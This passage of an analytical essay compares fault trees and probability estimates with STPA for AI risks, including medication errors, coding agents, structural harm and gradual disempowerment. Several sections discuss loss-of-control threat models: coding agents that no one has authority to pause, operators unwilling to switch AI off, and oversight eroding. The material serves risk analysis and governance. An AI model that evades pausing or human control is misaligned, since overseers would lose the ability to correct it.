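The group also analysed the system that holds a naval vessel in position. The vessel went into service based on the official assessment, and nobody acted on the STPA findings. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson thinks the accident resembled one of the scenarios the STPA team had identified.

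Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and her own group made the comparison. It still shows how easily an assessor can call something improbable after leaving out its most plausible causes. But Leveson also judges likelihood when she describes some of the Black Hawk scenarios as "relatively likely", and she could not say that the official ratings were too low without doing so.

Leveson also objects that the matrix's categories are too coarse. Suppose a hospital rates a hazard's yearly frequency and its injuries per occurrence as high if they are five or more, and low otherwise. A hazard that occurs four times a year and injures four people each time gets two low ratings. One that occurs six times a year and injures one person each time gets one high rating and one low. The matrix ranks the second hazard above the first, although it injures six people a year and the first injures sixteen.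 Leveson cites a 2008 paper by Anthony Cox, who found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare, which is a common pattern. This is a good reason to distrust the matrix, but an engineer could also avoid the mistake by multiplying the actual numbers.

### When several teams calculate the same risk

Rae, Alexander and McDermid looked for evidence that such numbers are any good. Rae and colleagues tested three claims that people make for quantitative risk assessment, from the strongest to the weakest:

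- **The total is accurate enough to base decisions on.** They conclude that this is false.
- **Calculating the numbers improves safety more than similar work without numbers would.** They find this plausible but untested.
- **Calculating the numbers has some benefit.** They accept this, but note that it is a weak defence of an expensive technique.

The first claim is hard to test directly. If analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is almost no evidence that they are right. A plant that averaged one accident every thousand years would still have a 96 per cent chance of running for forty years without one.

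Researchers can, however, check whether different teams get the same answer. In several exercises, teams used the same data about the same chemical plant, and methods they chose themselves, to estimate how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public. Their estimates often differed by a factor of more than a thousand. In the worst cases they differed by a factor of a million, so at least one estimate must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

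Many decisions need much better accuracy than that. Rae and colleagues describe an assessment of five American reactors against a limit of five early deaths in a million reactor-years. The estimates for two of the reactors were a tenth of the limit, so they were reassuring only if they were less than ten times too low. The exercises with wide disagreements concerned chemical plants. Nuclear analysts may well do better, but Rae and colleagues found no study with more encouraging results.

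Rae and colleagues still do not want engineers to give up quantification. They think a well-regulated industry needs estimates of the absolute size of its risks, and they warn that many of the same flaws affect assessments without numbers. The serious flaws they list include leaving out software, human actions and organisational failures, and assuming that a system is safe if it behaves as designed. Leveson would agree with every item, but she treats these flaws as a reason to replace the method, whereas Rae and colleagues treat them as signs of a bad assessment that reviewers should send back.

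Defenders of quantification often answer that the totals may be wrong but the comparisons are sound. Miller (2018), a safety consultant who stopped using quantitative assessments after ten years of producing them, disputes this in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*. If one option has a risk of 5 and another a risk of 4, and each figure could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the difference could be anything from 3 to −1, so the option rated safer might be the more dangerous one. His point applies to close comparisons. If one risk is a thousand times larger than another, the order will hold despite quite large errors, though perhaps not errors as large as those in the chemical plant exercises.

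Miller also describes how trying to lower a calculated risk can make a design worse. Databases of industrial leaks classify each leak by the nearest piece of equipment, so flanges, the bolted joints between pipes, appear to be a source of risk. Some companies therefore built installations with welded joints instead, which lowered the calculated risk. But workers use flanges to isolate equipment for inspection and repair, and Miller thinks the installations would have been safer with them.

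An analysis without numbers can also give false confidence. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in treating the probabilities as unknowable, but they warn that people may mistake a system that has passed a detailed STAMP analysis for a safe one.

### The drug order with weaker checks

The original calculation for the hospital was 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 wrong dose in 10,000 orders. Suppose that, after a year of good drafts, the doctors rely on the assistant so much that they miss half of its errors. The pharmacists have grown used to correct orders too, and now miss one error in five. The assistant makes as many mistakes as before. The result is

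0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 1 order in 500. The risk is twenty times as high. If the hospital handles 2,000 orders a day, patients now receive four wrong doses a day instead of one every five days.

This supports one of Leveson's objections, because the number depends on the state of the controls. The first figure was right for a hospital with careful checks, but a manager who still quoted it a year later would be badly mistaken. An STPA analyst would probably have listed the doctors' growing reliance as a loss scenario.

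The hospital can still put a number on its risk. The second figure is as much a probability as the first, and without both, the hospital would not know whether the doctors' new habits were a nuisance or an emergency. But it needs a way to keep the miss rates up to date. Each month it could slip 100 deliberately wrong drafts into the doctors' work and stop the pharmacy from releasing any that they approved. At the original rate, the doctors would miss about ten. If they missed twenty, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the hospital could act long before they were missing fifty.

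### Probability as a degree of belief

The doctors' miss rate is a frequency that the hospital can measure. Leveson is right that a design flaw has no failure rate, because the assistant either has the flaw or does not. But many statisticians also use probability to describe how strongly a person believes something. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) distinguish this kind of probability, which expresses a lack of knowledge, from the measurement of a physical property such as length. An engineer who gives a flaw a probability of 0.3 is as unsure that it exists as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag with three red balls and seven white ones.

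Suppose the vendor has updated the assistant, and the hospital's safety engineer wonders whether the new version sometimes uses old weights without any warning. Three of the last ten updates changed the assistant's behaviour in some such way, so she starts with a belief of 0.3. She thinks that the flaw, if it exists, would appear in about one in twenty test orders with an old weight. She runs 50 of these tests and sees no problem. If the flaw exists, the chance of 50 clean results is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. If it does not, a clean result is certain. By Bayes' rule, her new degree of belief should be

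(0.3 × 0.077) / (0.3 × 0.077 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.03

The tests have reduced her belief in the flaw from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent. A colleague who started at 90 per cent would still be at about 41 per cent after the same tests. They would disagree, but both could see why and could work out how many more tests would settle the matter. The calculation also depends on the guess of one in twenty. If the flaw appears only with an unusually worded record that neither of them thought to test, the 50 clean results mean very little.

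On this view, the answers from the teams in the chemical plant exercises reflected different knowledge and assumptions, rather than failed attempts to measure the same quantity. Rae and colleagues mention a similar standard, under which an assessment is valid if its probabilities describe the assessors' uncertainty well. That justifies using probability for design flaws, but it is little help to people living near the plant, who want to know how likely the gas is to kill them.

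### STPA findings in a fault tree

Nuclear engineers have a practical reason to combine STPA with probabilistic risk assessment. Power plants already have these assessments, but their owners are replacing old control equipment with digital systems, which can go wrong in ways the original analysts did not consider. In 2018 EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, published a combined method called HAZCADS. According to an overview by Sandia National Laboratories, analysts use STPA to identify how the digital equipment could go wrong, then add the results to the plant's existing risk model.

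In outline, the combination works like this:

1. The analysts use STPA to identify dangerous control signals, such as a command to close a valve that should stay open.
2. They find the place in the fault tree where the signal would matter. The tree may already include "valve closed", with a mechanical fault as the only cause.
3. They add the signal as another possible cause under an OR gate.
4. They estimate its probability, or try several values, and recalculate the top event.

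In a related project on cyber security, Sandia National Laboratories (2018) and EPRI added new events in this way without changing the rest of the plant's model. Weglian, Riley and Gibson (2023), in *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis*, also favour the combination. They think STPA is very good at identifying what could go wrong, but that the best assessment probably requires more than one technique.

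Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has developed a similar method for the digital systems that shut down a reactor and start its emergency equipment. These systems have several copies of each important part, which may all run the same software, so analysts include the copies in the STPA and look for common cause failures. The laboratory has also estimated the probability of these shared software failures from limited data (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024) and traced failures in both the systems' commands and the feedback they receive (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024).

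The fourth step is the weakest because the probability of an undiscovered software flaw is still largely a matter of judgement. Trying several values helps. If raising the flaw's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 hardly changes the probability of the top event, the exact value doesn't matter. If the change is large, engineers know the flaw deserves attention, even without a reliable total. Some findings are also hard to place in an existing tree. A dangerous valve command fits easily, but it is less obvious where to put the finding that nobody has the authority to stop a test.

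Analysts can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions and events in which the probability of each depends on the ones that influence it. This suits STPA's findings about people and organisations, because one condition can affect several safeguards. In the hospital, the condition might be that the staff have come to rely on the assistant. Suppose the safety engineer considers this 10 per cent likely.

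| State of the checks | Probability | Doctor's miss rate | Pharmacist's miss rate | Wrong doses in 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Reliant on the assistant | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |

The expected number of wrong doses in 10,000 orders is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. An analyst who averaged each miss rate first would get 0.14 for the doctor and 0.065 for the pharmacist. Multiplying these by 0.02, the share of drafts that are wrong, gives only 1.8 wrong doses in 10,000, because averaging leaves out that both checks weaken together. The network includes this connection, but the analyst has to find it first, and STPA is one way to do so.

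### Ranking by severity, control and knowledge

Some researchers want more guidance than an unranked list but do not trust a single number. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, conclude that STAMP and FRAM can reduce surprises by improving understanding of a system, but that decisions about risk also require other methods.

The simplest addition is to rank the findings by severity. In a method from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), analysts identify unsafe conditions of a ship's control actions, describe the worst outcome if nobody intervenes, and rank the outcomes by severity. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests prioritizing before the analysis starts, by choosing the losses that matter most and looking only for the unsafe control actions that could lead to them. This saves work, but it does not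 help when most of the findings could kill someone, as in the hospital.

Leveson's own suggestion is to keep the risk matrix but replace likelihood with the strength of the controls that engineers could apply. She gives four levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. The design eliminates the cause.
2. The design makes the cause less common or keeps it under control.
3. The system or its operators detect the problem and limit the harm.
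4. Only training and procedures stand in the way.

She reasonably assumes that stronger controls make a hazard less likely. The ranking is therefore still a rough guide to likelihood, and her position is less absolute than her objections suggest. She also accepts that engineers can calculate how much a backup helps in hardware.

Her group had used similar schemes at NASA. In one project, experts compared hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, none of which had a relevant accident record. They rated the severity of each hazard and how well engineers could mitigate it, and a program ranked the designs by a weighted average of the ratings. But the experts' categories were rough and the weights were a matter of choice. Leveson finds the same faults in risk matrices. In another project, on new tools for air traffic controllers, the group asked how much each tool might reduce the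 controllers' awareness of the traffic or weaken the skills they would need if it failed. A hospital could ask the same questions about its assistant.

It also helps to record how much anyone knows about a hazard. Two engineers may both estimate a probability of 0.1, one from thousands of records and the other from a hunch. Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, criticise the habit of treating uncertainty only as uncertainty about the calculated figures. Analysts can also ask whether relevant data exist, whether experts agree, and which assumptions would change the answer if false.

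The table applies these ideas to the hospital.

| Finding | Worst outcome | Strongest practical control | What the hospital knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses an out-of-date weight | Death | A program blocks the dose | A good deal, because it can run test orders |
| A repeating order continues after the patient's kidneys begin to fail | Death | An alert when kidney tests get worse | Something, from past orders and test results |
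| The doctors stop checking drafts carefully | Death | Training and reminders | Very little, because nobody has measured how many errors they miss |
| The vendor receives full patient records | Loss of privacy | The hospital stops sending them | Nearly everything, because it can see what it sends |

The hospital can immediately block the old weights and stop sending the records. The doctors' checking then looks like the most worrying finding, because the available control is weak and nobody knows how bad the problem is. The first step is to measure the miss rate. But if the hospital can afford the kidney alert or another pharmacist but not both, the table is not enough to choose between them. Somebody has to estimate how often each would prevent an injury.

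Kim and colleagues tried a more formal procedure on their seabed system. They adapted the risk priority number, a score engineers have long used to rank component failures, and defined three new criteria for scoring STPA findings. They judged 38 of the 130 unsafe control actions and 258 of the 976 loss scenarios to be much less critical than the rest. This removed about a quarter of the findings but still left a long list of 92 actions and 718 scenarios.

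### Estimates for AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the June 2026 study of coding agents, has the same difficulty with much less data. It explains that a ranking would require records of how often things go wrong and models of the consequences, neither of which AI companies publish. The analysts thought that estimates from public documents alone would look better founded than they were, so they left the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history, monitoring volume and reviewer workload.

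They also considered a calculation like SaferAI's for cyberattacks, but said it would not work for loss of control because there is no accepted way to break the process into steps, no catastrophic loss of control has occurred, and tests of how a model tends to behave are too immature to supply the numbers.

These are good reasons for outsiders not to publish a figure, but they differ from Leveson's. The analysts expect that a company with the right data could set priorities. Even a record with no accidents can limit the range of likely rates. If a company has run 10,000 similar sessions with an agent and none has caused serious harm, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If it plans to run a million sessions a month, up to about 300 of them could still cause serious harm. The calculation assumes that the sessions are alike, so the company would have to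 start counting again after a major update.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review, finds that AI risk estimation is still at an early stage. Established standards describe a risk by its severity and likelihood, but they allow words as well as numbers and do not require a single value. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company may likewise call a risk "moderate", describe it as unlikely but high in impact, or give a range of probabilities and a range of costs in euros.

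Ziosi and colleagues warn that a number can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express even on a rough scale. A single AI risk may also cover a set of scenarios that affect one another, so it is unclear which scenario a score should describe. The review proposes no solutions to these problems and leaves open how companies should present estimates that are honest about uncertainty and useful for decisions.

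### Decisions that need a ranking

A company does not need a probability to act on some of the coding-agent findings. For example, naming the person who may pause an agent takes an afternoon and costs almost nothing. Other decisions require at least a rough comparison of likelihoods.

The most common question is what to fix first. If analysts refuse to rank their findings, other people will still choose among them, perhaps by starting at the top of the list or with the easiest repair. The team that studied the hiking app, for example, passed over a deadly hazard.

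A safeguard with harmful side effects also requires staff to compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. If the hospital's block on old weights prevented one overdose a week and delayed thirty urgent orders by ten minutes each, the staff would have to judge how dangerous those delays were. They would find both hazards using STPA, but they could not use it to determine which was worse.

A company must also decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly set their own limits, based on what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm. They often leave no margin for errors in their tests. A rough estimate of risk can be enough to decide on release if it is far from the limit. If the limit is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster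 and the estimate is 1 in 100, the system is over the limit even if the estimate is a thousand times too high. But if the estimate is 1 in 2,000,000, an error of the size that Rae and colleagues report would make it worthless as evidence that the system is safe.

Finally, someone has to judge all the risks together. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' safety frameworks usually deal with one risk at a time and rarely explain how to combine them. The cost of cyberattacks is hard to add to a loss of privacy or a small chance of mass deaths. The review also leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. A company could settle this without calculation by deciding before testing which risks it will not trade against the others.

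## Do gradual and structural AI harms have a top event?

An analyst can rank a harm only if someone can name it. The top events in the earlier examples, such as a wrong dose or an exploding tank, were easy to name. Some harms that people expect from AI are harder to name, such as the hospital doctors' gradual loss of skill and growing dependence on one supplier's assistant.

A top event has to meet four conditions:

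- It either happens or does not happen.
- It happens at a particular time, so the analyst can ask what came before it.
- It happens in a system with a boundary, so the analyst knows where to look for causes.
- The people concerned agree that it is bad.

A plane crash meets all four, but the doctors' loss of skill does not clearly meet any of them. Skills fade gradually rather than on a particular day. The causes may include the supplier's prices and what medical schools teach, as well as the hospital's own decisions. Managers may also think the doctors are right to spend their time on something else, just as few people mind that accountants no longer add up columns by hand.

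### Structural risk

In 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in an unintended way, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. AI can also cause structural harm by changing incentives, institutions or dependence, with no single faulty system or malicious user behind it. They compare this to the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to bring about the war and widen it.

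Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. If the skier who triggered it had stayed at home, another probably would have. Rasmussen made a similar argument about organisations that drift towards danger.

Their main example does have a top event, nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a rival find a state's hidden missiles and submarines, that state might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis. A nuclear war would start on a particular date, and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad, so an analyst could put it at the top of a fault tree. But the analyst would not find an AI failure to put at the bottom, because the AI might work perfectly and play no part in the fighting, while still making other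 events in the tree more likely.

Their other examples include monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. These harms develop gradually, so it is much harder to say what the top event would be. A fault tree can therefore include structural causes, but it is hard to draw one for a gradual harm.

Some critics doubt that "structural risk" is a useful category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a perspective on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author calls sorting risks this way unnecessary and confusing, and suggests remembering that things go wrong through malice, incompetence and incentives, often all at once.

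The Uber crash shows why the categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The NTSB's report, published later that year, gives technical reasons for disabling Volvo's system, so the competitive motive is less certain than they suggest. Even if they are right, the crash was an accident with an obvious top event.

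The word "structural" can also excuse people too easily. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A reader of the *Clarifications* post argued that Uber's engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Another comment there points out that the law has several grades between intent and accident, including recklessness and negligence. Investigators who call a harm structural too soon may overlook a manager who could have prevented it, just as they may if they stop looking for causes once they reach the operator.

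### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In the "decisive" view, an extremely capable system causes the catastrophe abruptly. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

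Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust in governments, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

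This catastrophe has both a trigger (the cyberattack) and a top event (the collapse). The difficulty is that society can become fragile before the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on this scale happens once in ten years, and that 1 such attack in 1,000 leads to collapse in a healthy society, but 1 in 10 does in a fragile one. As the society becomes fragile, the yearly risk of collapse rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An analyst who studied only the attacks would miss this increase, because attacks are no more common than before.

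To include the increase, the analyst has to measure how fragile society has become. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds by combining risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and updating them regularly. She leaves evaluating these thresholds to other work.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it shows people what to monitor. It will be an advantage once researchers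 can say which measurements would count as a warning and which as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a harm that might never have a trigger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would have less reason to care what workers wanted.

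Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Even managers who dislike the trend will feel pressure to follow it. The effects also spread from one system to another. Companies that grow richer by replacing workers can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs.

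Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. An analyst could define this as a top event, for instance "most people in the country cannot afford enough food", but by then it would probably be too late to prevent it. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Growth is high, everyone has enough to eat, and no day is worse than the one before.

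People do not even agree that relative disempowerment is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If an analyst made "AI systems make most of the important decisions" the top event of a fault tree, readers would disagree about whether it was a catastrophe or a success.

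The same response includes a guess that these scenarios are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also raises the question of why people could not deal with the problems as they appear. A reader in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks more concretely how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people before building more for the AI systems.

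One of the paper's authors gives a partial answer in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, some problems would still require people to act together. Several small states in an arms race could fail to stop it even if each had a brilliant AI diplomat, because the diplomats would also be better at making threats and spotting traps. The author is unsure and says it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. That seems to be the right question, but nobody has the evidence to answer it.

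Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they treat technology as the main force in history and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. This is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit's group explains why they expect resistance to fail. But the outcome depends heavily on how strong the resistance would be, which neither paper estimates.

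Jedlička expects the path to be much less smooth. People who expect powerful AI could cause an upheaval before it arrives, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If he is right, the gradual change may well produce events with clear dates, such as a general strike or the fall of a government, though perhaps not the ones analysts were watching for.

### Would a threshold do?

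A defender of fault trees can reply that any gradual change becomes an event once someone chooses a threshold. We can test this with a hypothetical welfare agency that introduces an AI system to decide claims. At the start, 400 officials can decide a claim without the system, and that number falls by 60 a year.

| Years since the AI arrived | Officials who can decide a case without it | Share of them lost over the next year |
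|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 15% |
| 1 | 340 | 18% |
| 2 | 280 | 21% |
| 3 | 220 | 27% |
| 4 | 160 | 38% |
| 5 | 100 | 60% |
| 6 | 40 | |

If the analyst sets the threshold at 200, the tree is easy to draw:

- Fewer than 200 officials can decide a case without the AI, if **both** of these happen (AND):
  - Officials leave or lose the skill
  - The agency does not train enough replacements

This tree has a yes-or-no top event and a boundary, but the date of the event depends on the chosen threshold. The number falls to the threshold of 200 after three years and four months, but would take five years to reach a threshold of 100. Nothing unusual happens at the agency on either date. A minister who wanted to report no problem during a four-year term could set the threshold at 100.

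The tree also leaves out the feedback loop that drives the decline. If officials had gone on losing the skill at the first year's rate of 15 per cent, about 151 of them would still have it after six years, but only 40 do. As fewer people can decide cases, the agency sends more cases to the AI, so the remaining officials get less practice and newcomers have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. The tree includes both of these causes, but not how the decline makes them worse. An engineer who looked only at the second column might also miss the loop, since a steady loss of 60 a year does not look like an accelerating process.

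A threshold is more useful when it marks the point where people can no longer do something they need to do. Suppose the AI could be out of service for several weeks, and 2,000 people a week make urgent claims because they have no money for food or rent. If an official can decide ten claims a week by hand, the agency needs 200 officials. A better top event is then "urgent claims go undecided during an outage", which happens if the AI is out of service and fewer than 200 officials can replace it. This event would have a date, and nearly everyone would agree that it is bad. If long outages happen about once in 20 years, the yearly risk jumps from almost nothing to about 5 per cent when the number of officials drops below 200.

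The agency would have to act well before then. If training takes two years, it will lose another 120 officials during that time, so it has to start when 320 are left. That is one year and four months after the AI arrives, when four fifths of the officials can still do the work and few people would see a reason to worry.

This reasoning covers only outages. Some citizens may worry more that soon nobody at the agency will know enough about welfare cases to notice when the AI treats a group of claimants unfairly. That could happen with 300 officials left or with 50, depending on who they are and whether anyone listens to them. A threshold for this would be little better than a guess, but the agency might still want one as a commitment to review the system.

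### STPA without a triggering event

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system, so the analyst does not need to find a trigger. One hazard at the welfare agency could be that it cannot decide urgent claims without the AI. The analyst would then ask who decides how many cases the AI handles, who is responsible for training, and whether either of them knows how many officials can still decide claims without the AI. Managers might count the officials they employ, but that number could stay at 400 while the officials lose this ability. The agency could fix this by testing officials yearly and requiring them to decide some claims themselves.

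This analysis is better than the fault tree with the threshold of 200 because it includes the loop and leads to a remedy. The analyst still has to choose a threshold when defining "cannot", but the choice matters less because most of the useful questions do not depend on it.

STPA works well here because the agency has managers with the authority to change training and workload, and because almost everyone wants urgent claims decided. Without these conditions, it is much harder to use. Rismani and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people dispute which outcomes of AI are harmful. They define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, which lets an analyst include lost autonomy or creativity but does not settle what to do when stakeholders value opposite things.

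Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, looked for ways in which people could lose control of a system containing AI. Using STAMP, they went through each part of a control loop and listed how AI could undermine it. Several of their findings concern slow changes:

- People who should switch off an AI system may be unwilling to, because they depend on it.
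- Regulators may relax a safety rule after a few years without accidents, although the good record was partly luck.
- Rules that were adequate when someone wrote them may become outdated as AI improves.
- Regulators may never set a rule, because nobody feels responsible for it or because governments and companies cannot agree on one.

The first of these would apply to the welfare agency. After six years, its managers might discover that the AI was rejecting valid claims but keep it running because 40 officials could not replace it.

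To explain why governments and companies may not agree, Barrett and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that when there are at least three options, no method of combining everyone's rankings can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions in every case. Suppose three governments are choosing between banning a kind of AI system, licensing it and leaving it alone:

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
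|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | License | Leave alone |
| B | License | Leave alone | Ban |
| C | Leave alone | Ban | License |

Two of the three prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to leaving it alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to a ban, so whatever they choose, a majority would prefer something else. This is a real difficulty, but probably not the main one. The theorem does not rule out agreement in any particular case, and governments with different values regularly sign treaties, though getting them to comply is often harder than getting them to agree.

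Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement, in which people control one system that contains AI and is already in operation. They considered higher-level managers and regulators only as influences on the safety rules, and they left out harms that arise between separate systems. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with no single controller. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on these omitted parts. Barrett and colleagues also follow Leveson in expecting slow deterioration to end when a triggering event exposes the weaknesses, but no such event need occur in relative disempowerment.

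### Where nobody is in control

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects fault trees, event trees and bow ties partly because they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. This is a good objection to event trees, but a fault tree needs only a top event. The paper's definition of loss of control could probably serve as one, if someone specified how reliably and how quickly people must be able to stop the AI's changes.

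They also drew the boundary of their system around a single AI company. This allowed them to reach their findings about monitoring and authority, but it left rival companies in the environment. The analyst can assume the worst about those rivals and still require the company to stay safe. But according to Kulveit and colleagues, a company that accepts the cost of staying safe may lose its customers to one that does not. Its safeguards would then cover a shrinking share of the AI in use.

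An analyst could try to solve this by widening the boundary to include all the companies and putting a regulator above them, which is reasonable within one country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that legislatures, agencies and courts can change companies' incentives, and that the usual obstacle is a lack of money and expertise. But there is no equivalent authority over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If the adversaries reason the same way, each side's fear of the other could be enough to start the race.

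The analyst can record the missing controller as a finding, as the coding-agent study did when nobody had been assigned to pause a model. A company can correct that by appointing someone, but rival states would have to create a controller together, because nobody can appoint one over them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what such cooperation requires, and their list closely matches the four things Leveson says every controller needs.

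| What a controller needs | What the states would need |
|---|---|
| A model of the process | A shared definition of the problem |
| A goal | Agreement on where to draw the lines |
| A way of observing the process | Technical means of checking that everyone stays within them |
| A way of affecting the process | The political means to punish those who do not |

States have managed this before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 after thirty years. STPA could help negotiators notice that a proposed treaty had rules but no way of checking compliance, though it could not give them a reason to sign.

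### Models and indicators

Some researchers would represent gradual harms with system dynamics, a method for modeling quantities that affect one another. The analyst lists the quantities and writes down what makes each one rise or fall, and a computer calculates how they change over time. The model can include feedback loops and does not need a top event.

The welfare agency example shows what such a model can add. Suppose the agency still loses 60 skilled officials a year, but also trains enough new ones each year to make up 30 per cent of the shortfall from 400. The number of officials settles at 200 instead of falling to 40, because the shortfall is then 200 and the agency trains 60 people a year, as many as it loses. If it makes up only 15 per cent of the shortfall each year, the number keeps falling towards zero. The outcome depends on how strongly the agency responds to the shortfall,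 so it needs to find out how strong that response is.

Jedlička's criticism applies to these models too. A model that includes only loops that worsen the decline will always end in collapse. Kasirzadeh recommends simulations as a next step and says researchers would have to check them against historical data and experiments. An agency can look up how many people it trained last year, but no one has comparable data on how strongly a whole society would resist losing influence to AI. For now, models of society are probably better for comparing policies than for predicting when events will happen.

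Indicators require less theory. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of organisations that would each monitor one sector and share its findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find weakened controls before anything goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how far disempowerment has progressed. Two figures in their paper could serve as a baseline: workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent.

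A large fall in workers' share of income would be hard to miss after a century of stability, but its significance would depend on who owned the wealth. If most households owned shares in AI companies, they could lose wages without losing much influence over the economy. The same fall would be much more alarming if a few people owned nearly everything. Analysts would therefore also need to track the ownership of wealth, and perhaps how often governments still act on what voters want, which is harder to measure.

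They may also have less time than the word "gradual" suggests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the whole process could take only a handful of years. A statistic published once a year would then provide four or five readings, and an ordinary recession could explain the first two. Publishing an indicator could also change what it measures, because people react to forecasts. If the welfare agency announced that it would soon be unable to work without the AI, its officials might demand more training or leave for jobs with a better future.

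An indicator is most useful if someone has already promised to act on it. The welfare agency could decide on the first day to begin training when 320 officials are left. A government could likewise decide what it would do if the workers' share of income fell to 50 per cent. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it should decide soon, while it still depends on workers for most of its taxes.
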